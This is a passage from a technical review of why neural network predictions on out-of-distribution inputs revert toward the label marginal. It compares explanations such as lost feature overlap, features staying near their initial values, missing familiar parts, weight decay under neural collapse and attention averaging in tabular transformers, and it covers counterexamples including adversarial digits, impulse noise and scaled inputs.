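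The early solution may not be in the biases. When Rubruck and colleagues removed every bias from their convolutional networks, the outputs still moved to the OCS early in training on ordinary MNIST images. Images of digits have a lot in common, and their average can play the same role as an input that always equals 1. To test this, the researchers placed each class in its own part of a larger image so that classes no longer overlapped, and the early phase disappeared.

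A ReLU network without biases outputs zero when its signal is zero, whatever it learned early on. If the weights hold the optimal constant solution, the network produces it only while the input carries the shared average. As the signal vanishes, the output therefore goes to zero instead of reverting to that solution.

When a network has biases and its inputs are similar to one another, the biases and the weights can each supply part of the OCS. Suppose a one-layer linear network starts with all its parameters at zero, and the average training image has a squared length of 9. The first step of gradient descent adds some multiple of the mean label to the bias. Ignoring how the labels vary with the inputs, the change in the weights adds nine times as much to the output for the average image. The bias then supplies only a tenth of the constant, so removing the input signal would leave an output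 much too close to zero. Subtracting the average image from all the inputs before training would put the whole constant into the bias.

Kang and colleagues' measurement on trained networks is therefore more direct evidence than the early phase, even though it covers fewer kinds of data.

### Unfamiliar inputs in networks trained on unequal classes

Research on long-tailed data, where a few common "head" classes have most of the examples and many "tail" classes have few, offers a rough test of whether predictions revert to the label marginal or to a uniform distribution. If they revert to the label marginal, the model should assign unfamiliar inputs to the head classes, whereas reverting to a uniform distribution should produce no such preference.

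Several studies report this preference. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition with Calibrated Outlier Class Learning* (Miao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) describes unfamiliar inputs as often being classified into head classes. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) counts the errors of three detection methods on CIFAR10-LT, a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class has 100 times as many images as its smallest. With all three methods, most of the unfamiliar images that the detector mistook for familiar ones received head-class labels.

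Those counts leave out the unfamiliar images that the detectors correctly rejected, which are the ones most likely to have reverted. In the standard version of CIFAR10-LT, the largest class has about 40 percent of the labels. Complete reversion would assign every unfamiliar image to that class with only about 40 percent confidence, and a detector that looks for low confidence would reject most of them. The accepted images probably include many with confident predictions. Liu, Fu and colleagues attribute the pattern to head classes taking up more of the feature space, which would also attract unfamiliar images with long features. These methods also train on a separate collection of outliers, so the networks were not ordinary classifiers.

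Other findings link unfamiliar inputs to the rare, or tail, classes. *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) found that, in a network trained on CIFAR10-LT with one of the same methods, the features of unfamiliar images overlapped heavily with those of tail classes but were well separated from those of head classes. Feng and Ge (2025), in *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning*, describe unfamiliar inputs being confused with both head and tail classes.

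An unfamiliar image can have features like those of a tail class and still receive a head-class label. If its features give only a weak signal, biases that favor the common classes can determine the label, as they did for the third-class image in the 50/30/20 example once its signal had shrunk enough. But the overlap alone doesn't show that this happens.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Detecting Out-of-distribution Data through In-distribution Class Prior* that the label marginal is the right default for unfamiliar inputs. They assume that an unfamiliar image carries no information about the familiar labels. By the definition of independence, the probabilities of those labels given the image then equal the label shares. This result describes an ideal predictor, so to apply it to a trained network, they also assume that the network's softmax output equals those ideal probabilities.

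Their experiments test the idea indirectly. They trained a ResNet101 on a heavily skewed sample of ImageNet and tried to detect images from four other datasets, using scores they had adjusted for the label marginal. The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar images that each score wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95 percent of familiar ones, averaged over the four datasets.

| Detection score | Adjustment | Before | After |
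|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | Subtract each class's label share before taking the largest value | 95.4 | 94.5 |
| GradNorm, based on the gradient of the divergence from a uniform output | Replace the uniform distribution with the label marginal | 80.5 | 70.1 |
| ODIN, softmax confidence with scaled-down logits | Lower the score of predictions that resemble the label marginal | 95.5 | 72.7 |
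| Energy, based on the sum of the exponentials of the logits | Lower the score of predictions that resemble the label marginal | 95.3 | 78.8 |

Three of the four scores improved substantially, as one would expect if predictions for unfamiliar images resembled the label marginal more than predictions for familiar images did. But a confident prediction of a common class also resembles the marginal under cosine similarity, which the adjustment for ODIN and Energy uses. If three classes have shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent, a prediction with all its probability on the first class has a cosine similarity of 0.81 to the marginal, compared with 0.32 for one with all its probability on the third. Confident predictions of common classes could therefore explain the improvement without any reversion.

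Jiang and colleagues found that most of the adjustment's gain for GradNorm came from separating unfamiliar images from familiar tail-class images. Confident tail-class predictions are far from the label marginal, so the adjustment would help with tail-class images even if the default prediction for unfamiliar images were something other than the label marginal.

A more direct test would be to train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR10-LT, without added outliers, and average its softmax outputs over all the unfamiliar images, including those a detector would reject. If the outputs reverted completely to the OCS, the largest class would average about 40 percent and the smallest about 0.4 percent, whereas with a uniform default every class would average 10 percent.

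## Other explanations, and reversion without small features

Kang and colleagues attribute the small features of unfamiliar inputs to lost overlap with the weights. Other researchers explain them by how training moves features, by the absence of familiar object parts, or by weight decay. Some networks give nearly the same output for all inputs far from the training data even though the features of those inputs have the usual norm, so a constant output alone is not evidence of small features.

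### Features that stay near their starting point

Before training, a network's weights are random, and its features for very different images lie close together. Huang, Li and colleagues (2020) propose in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that training moves familiar features away from this region and leaves unfamiliar ones behind. The unfamiliar features gather around a point they call the feature space singularity, $F^*$, and they use the distance from it to detect OOD inputs.

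Their explanation follows from the chain rule. If $F_t(x)$ is the feature of input $x$ at training time $t$, gradient descent moves it according to

$$\frac{dF_t(x)}{dt} = -\sum_{m} \Theta_t(x, x_m)\, g_m, \qquad \Theta_t(x, x_m) = \frac{\partial F_t(x)}{\partial \theta}\,\frac{\partial F_t(x_m)}{\partial \theta}^{\top},$$

where $\theta$ collects the weights and biases, and $g_m$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the feature of training example $x_m$. The $g_m$ are the same for every $x$, so only the matrices $\Theta_t(x, x_m)$ can make one input move farther than another. They measure how much a parameter change that moves the feature of $x_m$ also moves the feature of $x$. If they are close to zero for every training example, the feature of $x$ hardly moves.

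For a single linear layer, $F(x) = Ax$, the matrix $\Theta$ is the identity matrix multiplied by the inner product of $x$ and $x_m$. Training would never change the output for an image orthogonal to every training image. If an image's inner products with the training images were all a tenth of some digit's, its output would move a tenth as far as that digit's. Doubling an image's brightness would double the movement of its output, which helps explain why Huang and colleagues limit their claim to inputs of bounded norm.

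They tested the idea by training LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST digits and then feeding it pictures of clothing from FashionMNIST. At the start of training, the features of digits and clothing lay together near $F^*$. The digit features then moved faster and ended up far from $F^*$, while the clothing features stayed close. Digits and clothes both fill the middle of the picture, so raw pixel overlap probably doesn't explain the difference.

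Poor-quality images of familiar classes showed a similar pattern. In a face-recognition network, the images nearest $F^*$ were not faces, those farther out were low-quality faces, and the farthest were high-quality faces. Huang and colleagues also found that their method detected corrupted ImageNet photographs more reliably as the corruption grew stronger. But the method combines distances from several layers, using weights fitted on a sample that includes corrupted pictures, so this result doesn't show that the last-layer features approached $F^*$.

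$F^*$ need not be the origin. Huang and colleagues estimate it by feeding random noise to the trained network and averaging the resulting features. If $F^*$ is far from the origin, unfamiliar inputs share the output $WF^* + b$ without having short features. For example, if $F^*$ lay 3 units from the origin in the cat direction and the biases were zero, the toy classifier for cats, dogs and horses would give every unfamiliar image a 98 percent probability of being a cat. The equation can therefore explain why outputs converge, but not why the shared output would be the OCS.

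With biases, the features of unfamiliar inputs can also move away from where they started while staying together. In a linear feature layer, biases add the identity matrix to $\Theta$ for every pair of inputs, so training adds the same shift to all features, however unfamiliar the input.

If $F^*$ lies near the origin, this account predicts that unfamiliar features are short only relative to familiar ones, because familiar features grow during training while unfamiliar ones keep roughly their initial length.

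### Missing familiar parts

Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, describe many units in the feature layer as detectors that are positive when a certain pattern is in the image and zero otherwise. A class's logit is a weighted sum of these activations. A new kind of object contains fewer of these patterns, so it activates fewer detectors and gets smaller logits. The hypothesis is that the largest logit works as an OOD score mainly because familiar patterns are absent, not because the network detects anything new. Park and colleagues give a related interpretation of the feature norm, as the confidence of a classifier hidden within the layer.

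Dietterich and Guyer first counted active units in a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. On average, about 10 units had an activation above 1 for images from the six known classes, compared with 6 for images from the other four. If all active units had the same activation and the rest were zero, a drop from 10 to 6 would shorten the feature by 23 percent. If each active unit also added the same amount to the logit, the logit would fall by 40 percent.

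To find out which units respond to the object and not the background, they used PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with object outlines marked. They trained a network on eight classes, including dogs and trains, mostly on images from ImageNet, and held out seven other classes, including cats and buses. For each photograph of a known class, they made a copy with the object blurred and the background intact. A unit counted as a presence detector for a class if blurring lowered its average activation by more than 0.02, and as an absence detector if blurring raised it by more than 0.02.

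They then compared images of the held-out classes with the average image of the class the network assigned them. The table shows the result for the image with the smallest top logit.

| Type of unit | Weight for the assigned class | Reduction in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Presence detector | Positive | 6.23 |
| Absence detector | Negative | 1.11 |
| Presence detector | Negative | 0.13 |
| Absence detector | Positive | 0.05 |

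Presence detectors with positive weights produced 83 percent of the total reduction across the four groups. This image is the most extreme case, but the same group also accounted for nearly all the variation in the top logit across the 857 images of held-out classes. For the images that looked most familiar to the network, these detectors instead contributed more than they did for an average familiar image.

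The blurred copies are relevant to reversion under covariate shift because they are degraded images of known classes. In the two classes that Dietterich and Guyer plot, blurring the object lowered the logit on average, but they did not measure whether the predictions approached the OCS. The blurring also left the object's outline in place, so a unit that responds only to the outline would not count as responding to the object.

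The familiarity hypothesis is compatible with lost overlap, since inactive detectors can cause a feature to miss the directions that the next weights amplify. But it predicts more specifically which inputs have features with small norms. A picture that absurdly combines familiar wheels, ears and wings should still activate many detectors, even though nothing like it was in the training data.

The familiarity hypothesis also does not require the features of unfamiliar inputs to lie exactly at the origin. Dietterich and Guyer point out that a ReLU network can build an absence detector by subtracting a pattern's activation from a large positive bias. This unit is active when the pattern is missing, so even an image with no familiar patterns can have a nonzero feature. The output for that image then depends partly on the absence detectors, and the hypothesis does not predict whether their contributions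 add up to the OCS.

### Weight decay under neural collapse

Lanzillotta and colleagues study networks trained on a series of tasks, each with new data. Once the data for an old task are gone, its classes behave much like classes the network never saw. To analyze both kinds of class, they assume neural collapse on the current training data and define a class as OOD if its average feature is orthogonal to the active subspace.

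Under neural collapse, the output weights lie within the active subspace, so changing a feature outside that subspace doesn't change the loss. The gradient of the loss then gives no reason to maintain the outside part, but weight decay keeps shrinking the weights that produce it. Lanzillotta and colleagues derive that the average feature of an OOD class follows

$$\mu(t) = (1 - \eta\lambda)^{t - t_0}\, \mu(t_0),$$

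where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay, $t$ counts training steps and $t_0$ is a step after neural collapse has set in. With any positive weight decay, the average goes to the origin.

This decay can be very slow. Their main CIFAR-100 experiments used a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001, so the average feature shrinks by one part in 100,000 per step and takes about 69,000 steps to halve. Each task had 5,000 images, and the network trained for the equivalent of 200 passes through them in batches of 64, or about 15,600 steps. Even if neural collapse had held from the first step, the average feature would shrink by only 14 percent during a task, according to the formula.

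The formula treats features as roughly linear in the weights. In a bias-free ReLU network with $L$ layers below the output, multiplying every weight by $1-\eta\lambda$ multiplies the features by $(1-\eta\lambda)^L$, so they would shrink about $L$ times as fast. Batch normalization counteracts this shrinkage because it cancels the scale of the weights just before it.

The derivation also assumes that the loss never moves unfamiliar features outside the active subspace. Huang and colleagues' equation implies that this holds when the gradients $g_m$ all lie in the active subspace, as they do under neural collapse, and $\Theta$ is a multiple of the identity, as it is for a single linear layer. In a deeper network, $\Theta$ can change the direction of the movement. For example, the matrix with rows $(1, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 1)$ turns a push of $(1, 0)$ into a movement of $(1, 0.5)$. If only the first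 coordinate belongs to the active subspace, part of this movement is outside it, and the exponential decay is only an approximation.

### A zero average with confident predictions

Even if the formula holds exactly, it describes the average feature of a class, and individual features can remain long. Lanzillotta and colleagues find that the variance is of the order of

$$\beta_t + (1-\eta\lambda)^{2(t-t_0)},$$

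where $\beta_t$ is the squared length of the centered class means of the training data. The second term disappears over time, but the first remains as long as the familiar classes stay apart.

In the toy classifier, the features of an unfamiliar class can average to zero even when none of them is small and none of the predictions has reverted. Suppose the class consists of three images, with features of length 6 in the cat, dog and horse directions. Their average is zero, so the class is OOD by Lanzillotta and colleagues' definition, but the network assigns each image to a different class with more than 99.9 percent confidence.

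Lanzillotta and colleagues also prove that their definition is equivalent to a uniform average output, provided that neural collapse holds and the output layer has no biases. Under these conditions, each class's weight vector is proportional to its centered mean, and the centered means add up to zero, so the logits of any feature also add up to zero. If the average feature is orthogonal to all the class means, every average logit is zero and softmax gives a uniform distribution. Conversely, a uniform distribution requires equal logits, and because they add up to zero, each must be zero. The average feature is therefore orthogonal to the active subspace.

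This proof averages logits, and averaging probabilities can give a different result. Suppose one image has a feature of length 6 in the cat direction and six others have features of length 1 in the opposite direction. The average feature is zero, so the average logits give a uniform distribution. But the average probability of cat is 23 percent, compared with 39 percent each for dog and horse.

A uniform output is the OCS only when the classes are balanced. If the output layer had biases, the average logits in this argument would equal those biases instead of zero.

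In CIFAR-100 experiments, Lanzillotta and colleagues projected the average features of unseen and forgotten classes onto the active subspace. The projections were close to zero, and those of earlier classes collapsed soon after the network started training on a new task. This supports their definition as a description of class averages, but we can't infer from it how many individual images had small features or unconfident predictions.

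### Attention that averages the whole table

In tabular foundation models, a constant prediction can come from a feature that isn't small at all. As described earlier, these transformers predict the label of a new row from a table of labelled rows, and a very remote row can end up giving all of them about equal weight. *When to Trust a PFN* derives the resulting feature from a simplified model with one attention layer. Each labelled row $s$ gets a weight proportional to

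$$\exp\big(v(x)^\top W_q\, s\big),$$

where $v(x)$ encodes the new row and $W_q$ is a learned matrix. If this quantity is nearly the same for all labelled rows, attention returns their plain average. After another learned matrix has transformed that average, the result is a feature $\phi_\infty$ that is the same for every such new row, and the prediction is the softmax of $W\phi_\infty$. Nothing makes $\phi_\infty$ short.

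The proof assumes that the weights become equal for remote rows, which distance alone doesn't guarantee. Suppose each score is the new row's value multiplied by the labelled row's value. With labelled rows at 1 and 2, a new row at 1 produces scores of 1 and 2, and the weights are 27 and 73 percent. A new row at 10 produces scores of 10 and 20, and more than 99.99 percent of the weight goes to the labelled row at 2. The weights become equal only if the encoding makes all the scores similar, for example because the remote row points in a direction unrelated to the differences between labelled rows.

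The model trains on millions of synthetic tables, but for a user the relevant OCS is the share of each label in the table the model receives. Attention could recover those shares, because each labelled row carries its label, so an average over rows includes the average label. The later layers would still have to turn that average into the right probabilities, which the proof doesn't guarantee. A model could average the rows perfectly and still output a distribution that is too flat or too confident.

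The paper's two illustrations don't settle the matter, because it doesn't compare the default predictions with the label shares in the table. It describes the default as nearly uniform on data about forest types and as "low income" on data about incomes. The effect on accuracy depends on which labels the remote rows have. Accuracy fell by 83.5 percentage points on the forest data, where the shifted rows came mostly from a different kind of forest, but rose by 9.4 points on the income data, where low incomes were more common in the shifted group.

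The paper describes this complete collapse as a limiting case. Its theorem about detecting shifts needs the weaker condition that the features of familiar and shifted rows are nearly perpendicular after centering. None of the ten benchmarks checked for this condition met it, so rows in real data probably rarely reach a fully constant prediction.

### Predictions that level off at two values

Transformers that learn regression from examples in their input can also give constant outputs, for a different reason. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* reports experiments in which a transformer was given points on a polynomial and had to predict the polynomial's value at a new point. During training, the inputs and the polynomials' coefficients were between −1 and 1. As the new point moved far outside that range, the predictions leveled off at one value for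 negative inputs and another for positive inputs. These values did not depend on the polynomial or the examples.

The paper attributes the limited range of the predictions to a layer normalization just before the output layer. This normalization gives nearly every 256-dimensional vector in these experiments a length of 16 before its learned scale and shift are applied. Familiar and unfamiliar inputs therefore have last-layer features of about the same length, and the output cannot exceed a fixed bound.

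A bound alone doesn't make predictions settle at particular values. A simplified calculation shows how they can. Suppose that far from the training range the vector before normalization is approximately $xu + c$, where $x$ is the new point and $u$ and $c$ are fixed vectors. Dividing by the length gives

$$\frac{xu + c}{\lVert xu + c\rVert} \;\to\; \pm \frac{u}{\lVert u\rVert} \qquad \text{as } x \to \pm\infty.$$

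The feature approaches one direction on the right and the opposite direction on the left, and each direction produces its own output. The paper's full analysis is consistent with this. For very large inputs, the attention update depends mostly on the new point and the learned weights, and little on the examples.

Attention here behaves opposite to the idealized tabular model. The researchers measured its spread by the effective context size, $1/\sum_j a_j^2$, where $a_j$ is the weight on position $j$. This equals the number of positions when the weights are equal and 1 when a single position has all the weight. For straight-line functions, it fell to about 1.8 in the first layer when new points came from a range nine times as wide as in training.

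The limiting values are not the OCS in general. The OCS for squared error is the average training label, which is zero here because the coefficients are symmetric around zero. The two limits differ, so they can't both be zero. The limits also can't be the average label of the examples in the input, since they don't change with those examples.

Removing the bound did not make the transformer extrapolate correctly. A network trained from scratch without the last normalization had an error of 0.0000044 on familiar straight-line problems, slightly better than the original network's 0.000009. When the coefficients came from a range ten times as wide, its error was 36, compared with 27 for the original. The normalization limits the size of the predictions, but the network trained without it had not learned a general regression rule either.

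### How to tell the explanations apart

The explanations differ in where they expect unfamiliar features to gather and in what makes them gather there.

| Explanation | Where unfamiliar features gather | Role of depth | Role of weight decay | Role of training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost overlap (Kang and colleagues) | Near the point that the biases alone produce | More layers give more chances to lose the signal | Not required, though training must favor small weights | Theory describes late training |
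| Little movement (Huang and colleagues) | Near the starting point, apart from a shared shift | Changes which inputs count as similar | Not required | The gap opens as familiar features move |
| Missing parts (Dietterich and Guyer) | Where presence detectors are silent | No specific role | No specific role | Detectors must have formed |
| Weight decay (Lanzillotta and colleagues) | Class averages at the origin, individual features possibly elsewhere | Absent from the formula | Drives the shrinkage | Exponential decay after neural collapse |
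| Equal attention (*When to Trust a PFN*) | At the transformed average of the labelled rows | Proof covers one attention layer | None | None once the model is trained |

Weight decay is unlikely to be the main cause of reversion. Three networks in Kang and colleagues' study showed the trend without weight decay, which acts slowly at common settings. The timing of the gap also suggests an earlier cause. In Huang and colleagues' LeNet experiment, digits and clothing separated quickly, but the weight-decay formula and the low-rank theorems describe what happens after the network has fitted its training data. The loss of overlap could still widen the gap later.

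Kang and colleagues, however, found that the signal from unfamiliar inputs weakened more in deeper layers, which fits the idea that successive weight matrices filter it out. Little movement could also produce this pattern if deeper layers respond more specifically to the training data, so the pattern alone doesn't distinguish the two explanations. Testing a network with one hidden layer would help, because the movement equation still gives reason to expect a gap in feature norms there, while the theory of low-rank weights gives little.

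A more complete test would be to train networks with and without weight decay, saving each one at the start and at regular intervals, and to record the features of the same unfamiliar images at every save. If little movement is the main cause, these features should stay near their starting point while those of familiar images move away. If weight decay is the main cause, the class averages of the unfamiliar features should shrink at a rate that doubles when the weight decay doubles. If lost overlap is responsible, $W\phi$ should remain too small even after the unfamiliar features are stretched to the usual length, because they would still point in the wrong direction.

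## Where the pattern breaks

Some unfamiliar inputs increase a network's feature norms and push its predictions away from the OCS. Kang and colleagues found two examples, adversarial digits and portraits with impulse noise. In theory, scaling up an input can have the same effect, because a ReLU network's features usually grow without limit as the multiplier increases. All of these inputs are OOD, so unfamiliarity alone does not make features shrink.

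### Adversarial digits

An adversarial image is an ordinary image with small changes chosen to mislead a network. Kang and colleagues made theirs from MNIST digits with the fast gradient sign method, which calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss, then shifts each one that way by the same small amount. The altered digits had a higher OOD score than ordinary held-out digits, yet the classifier's predictions for them were farther from the OCS, and their features had larger norms throughout the network.

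The predictions can't have changed much, because a prediction with 99 percent confidence is already almost as far from the OCS as possible. The feature norms are therefore more informative.

Kang and colleagues suggest that the attack brings the features into closer alignment with the weights. To see how much alignment can matter, suppose a logit is a weighted sum of 784 pixels, each with a weight of 0.05 or −0.05. If noise moves each pixel up or down by 0.1 at random, the logit typically changes by about 0.14, because most of the effects cancel. If each pixel instead moves by 0.1 in the direction of its weight's sign, the change to the image has the same length, but the logit rises by 3.92, which is 28 times as much.

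Hein and colleagues found a similar contrast with images that contain no object. They made noise images from random pixels and from training images with shuffled pixels, then smoothed them. They then adjusted each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, to make the network as confident as possible. The table gives the mean confidence of four ordinary classifiers, in percent.

| Training data | Familiar test images | Noise | Noise adjusted for confidence |
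|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1 | 46.3 | 100.0 |
| SVHN | 98.0 | 72.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9 | 82.5 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1 | 61.4 | 100.0 |

The adjusted images still had no structure resembling the training images. Each network was less confident on plain noise than on familiar images, as reversion would predict, but a directed search within a small distance of the same noise removed the effect completely. Reversion therefore offers no protection against an adversary, though these images are little evidence of how a network behaves on inputs it receives by chance.

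### Impulse noise on portraits

Kang and colleagues added impulse noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white, to the UTKFace portraits and tested the age-estimation networks whose predictions had moved toward the OCS under blur. The predictions moved away from the OCS as the noise increased. The feature norm in the internal layer they examined, which had fallen with more blur, also rose with more impulse noise.

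The networks also predicted higher ages for noisier portraits. Kang and colleagues are not sure why, but they suggest that the networks had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. Impulse noise would add uneven texture, and blur would remove it.

Part of the explanation may simply be contrast, which impulse noise increases and blur reduces. Suppose a portrait's pixels have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Turning a tenth of them black or white in equal numbers raises the standard deviation to about 0.25, so the input vector is 23 percent longer after the mean is subtracted. But noise also lengthened the CIFAR-10 input vectors on average, and there the signal in the later layers shrank, so the result also depends on what the network has learned to respond to.

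A higher predicted age doesn't always increase the distance to the OCS. In the earlier example of three people, raising the prediction from 30 years to the mean of 40 reduced the distance from 1.31 to 1.20. If noise raises the prediction to 70 and its standard deviation stays at 4, the distance rises to 2.17. The average distance can therefore grow only if many predictions overshoot the mean, start above it, or have a smaller standard deviation. Kang and colleagues do not report these possibilities separately.

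If the wrinkle explanation is right, noise should shift a portrait's features, on average, in roughly the same direction as the shift from the average features of young faces to those of old faces. One could test this by comparing the two directions.

### Scaling an input by 1, 10 and 100

Hein and colleagues' theorem about distant inputs rests on the geometry of ReLU networks. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region its output is a linear function plus a constant. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can never return to it. If one multiplies an input $x$ by a growing factor $t$, the result $tx$ must eventually stay in a single region. There the logit of class $k$ is

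$$z_k(tx) = t\, v_k^\top x + a_k,$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed. The class with the largest $v_k^\top x$ pulls ahead of the others in proportion to $t$, and its softmax probability tends to 1. The proof requires only that no two classes have the same $v_k$ in a region, and it covers almost every direction.

Biases lose their influence along the way. The first layer gives

$$\max(0,\; tWx + b) = t\,\max\!\left(0,\; Wx + \tfrac{b}{t}\right),$$

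so at a scale of 100 the bias counts for a hundredth as much relative to the input. In reversion, by contrast, the biases determine nearly the whole output.

A small network shows the difference. It has two classes, A with 80 percent of the training labels and B with 20 percent, and its output biases are the logarithms of those shares. Its two hidden units are

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_2 - 0.5),$$

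and both add their activation to the logit of B. Without any signal the network gives B a probability of 20 percent, which is the OCS. Take the input (0.3, 0.1) and scale it up:

| Scale | Input | Hidden units | Feature norm | Logit of B minus logit of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.2, 0 | 0.2 | −1.19 | 23% |
| 10 | 3, 1 | 2, 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.11 | 75% |
| 100 | 30, 10 | 20, 9.5 | 22.1 | 28.11 | over 99.99% |

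The second hidden unit switches on at a scale of 5. From there on, the difference between the logits is exactly $0.3t - 1.89$. The prediction starts close to the OCS and moves away from it as the input becomes more extreme.

Having finitely many regions guarantees only that the network's output eventually becomes a straight line. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed that this happens quickly. For infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer, trained on squared error, they proved that the slope along any direction from the origin approaches a constant, with an error that shrinks like $1/t$. They also trained finite networks of various depths and widths and fitted straight lines to the predictions outside the training range. The $R^2$ of the fit, which is 1 for a perfect line, was always above 0.99.

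The slope can be zero, which makes the output constant along that direction. Reversion requires a zero slope far from the data, but Xu and colleagues' theorem gives no reason to expect one. Smooth activations don't necessarily help either. Rocha and colleagues tested a GELU network that had learned $x^2$ between −3 and 3. At 200 and −200, it returned about 1,100 and 1,180, while the correct value is 40,000.

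Reverting to the mean label is wrong when the true function keeps growing outside the training range. Rocha and colleagues point out that a ReLU network can learn $|x|$ from a bounded interval around zero and extrapolate it almost without error, because both the network and $|x|$ are piecewise linear. Xu and colleagues proved that a wide network recovers a linear function everywhere if it has enough training data covering all directions.

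### Farther away and different in kind

Scaling up an input moves it farther from the training data without changing its direction. In a ReLU network without biases, the features also become longer but keep their direction, so they overlap with the next layer's strong directions exactly as much as before. A sketch or a rotated digit can point in a new direction without being any longer than a training image, so its features can overlap less with those strong directions.

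Images also can't move outward indefinitely. If pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, any scale above 1 makes a picture with a fully white pixel invalid. In the small network above, the same limit would stop the input (0.3, 0.1) at a scale of 3.3, where B still has a probability of only 33 percent. Hein and colleagues therefore note that their theorem does not apply directly to images.

They still found confident predictions for images within the allowed pixel range. They scaled up images of uniform random noise until each classifier reached 99.9 percent confidence, then set every pixel value above 1 to 1.

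| Training data | Median scale needed | Share of images with over 95% confidence after the reset |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

At a scale of 8.1, the reset affects about 88 percent of the pixel values, so the picture is mostly white with darker specks. The scale came from a search for confident predictions, but the search varied only the scale, not individual pixels. Restricting pixels to valid values therefore rules out the theorem's infinite distances, but it doesn't rule out confident predictions on images that look nothing like the training data.

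### Softmax, normalization and high dimension

Rocha and colleagues propose to reconcile growth with reversion by restricting their claim of divergence to regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalization. In other cases, they argue, softmax keeps the output from diverging, normalization layers limit the activations, and in high dimensions a network given a sufficiently distant input outputs little more than its bias.

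Softmax keeps probabilities between 0 and 1 but doesn't stop them from approaching 1. Diverging logits push the prediction toward certainty, which for balanced classes is as far from the OCS as a prediction can get. Softmax also isn't necessary for reversion, since Kang and colleagues' reward predictors and Gaussian networks reverted without it.

The argument about normalization holds only for some kinds of normalization. Batch normalization shifts and rescales activations by stored values, so their size has no limit. With a stored mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4, activations of 10, 100 and 1,000 become 2, 24.5 and 249.5. Layer normalization does limit the size of activations, but the signal from unfamiliar inputs also shrank in Kang and colleagues' networks without it.

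How much does layer normalization guarantee? Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, studied infinitely wide networks trained to convergence on squared error. They proved that for fully connected ReLU networks without layer normalization, some training sets lead to predictions that grow without limit, while a single such layer anywhere in the network keeps the average prediction over random starting weights bounded. Their printed bound grows only with the square root of the largest label, which can't be right because doubling every label doubles the prediction. A standard argument gives

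$$|\mathbb{E} f(x)| \;\le\; \max_i |y_i| \,\sqrt{\frac{C n}{\lambda_{\min}}},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $C$ is a constant that depends on the architecture, and $\lambda_{\min}$ measures how distinct the examples are to the network. With $C = 1$, 10,000 examples and $\lambda_{\min} = 0.01$, the limit is a thousand times the largest label. A prediction can stay within such a bound and be nowhere near the OCS.

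The limit can still be useful in practice. Ziomek and colleagues trained networks on small proteins to predict a measure of structural difference, then tested them on larger ones. On the larger proteins, the $R^2$ was 0.50 with layer normalization and 0.31 without it, although the networks performed almost equally well on small proteins. But bounded predictions can also be wrong. On one-dimensional toy problems, the predictions leveled off outside the training range even when the true function was a straight line.

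High dimension is the most plausible of Rocha and colleagues' three conditions, but they describe its effect without deriving it. Ziomek and colleagues offer a possible reason, using a function $k(x, x')$ that measures how strongly training on one input changes the output for another. They suggest that with ReLU and very many input dimensions, $k$ is nearly constant for inputs of moderate length, and most possible inputs in that range are OOD.

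A simple calculation shows what this would imply. Suppose $k$ equals $c$ for every pair of different training examples and $c + a$ for an example paired with itself. If an unfamiliar input has the value $c'$ with every training example, the average prediction for it is

$$\frac{c'\, n}{a + c\, n}\;\bar y,$$

where $\bar y$ is the mean label. With $c = c' = 0.1$, $a = 0.9$ and 1,000 examples, this is 99 percent of the mean label, practically the OCS. If $c'$ is only 0.05, it is half the mean label. So a nearly constant $k$ can lead to reversion, provided the unfamiliar input is about as similar to the training examples as they are to one another. Real training data can't be quite this uniform, because then familiar test inputs would get the mean label too.

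Ziomek and colleagues also argue that the geometry behind unlimited growth is unlikely in high dimensions, because their proof uses training inputs that all point in broadly similar directions, and random high-dimensional vectors are nearly perpendicular. But raw pixel values are never negative, so even two images of uniform noise between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, however many pixels they have. The argument holds only for inputs centered around zero, as they roughly are after the usual preprocessing, and even then images of the same kind of object share a lot of structure.

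The exceptions that Kang and colleagues report are the main difficulty for this reconciliation. The same age-estimation networks reverted toward the OCS under blur and moved away from it under impulse noise, although the architecture and the number of pixels did not change. The adversarial digits fooled a softmax classifier whose inputs have hundreds of dimensions. Softmax, normalization and dimension are properties of the network or the data format, so they cannot explain why one corruption shrinks the features while another enlarges them.

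### Layers that amplify unfamiliar inputs

Unfamiliar inputs can also have small feature norms at one depth and large ones at another. In *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Yu, Shin and colleagues (2022) measured activations after each block (a small group of layers) of a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. Images from other datasets activated the second-to-last block only weakly, as expected, but activated the last block strongly. Norms in the last block separated familiar from unfamiliar images poorly because the two groups' values overlapped so much.

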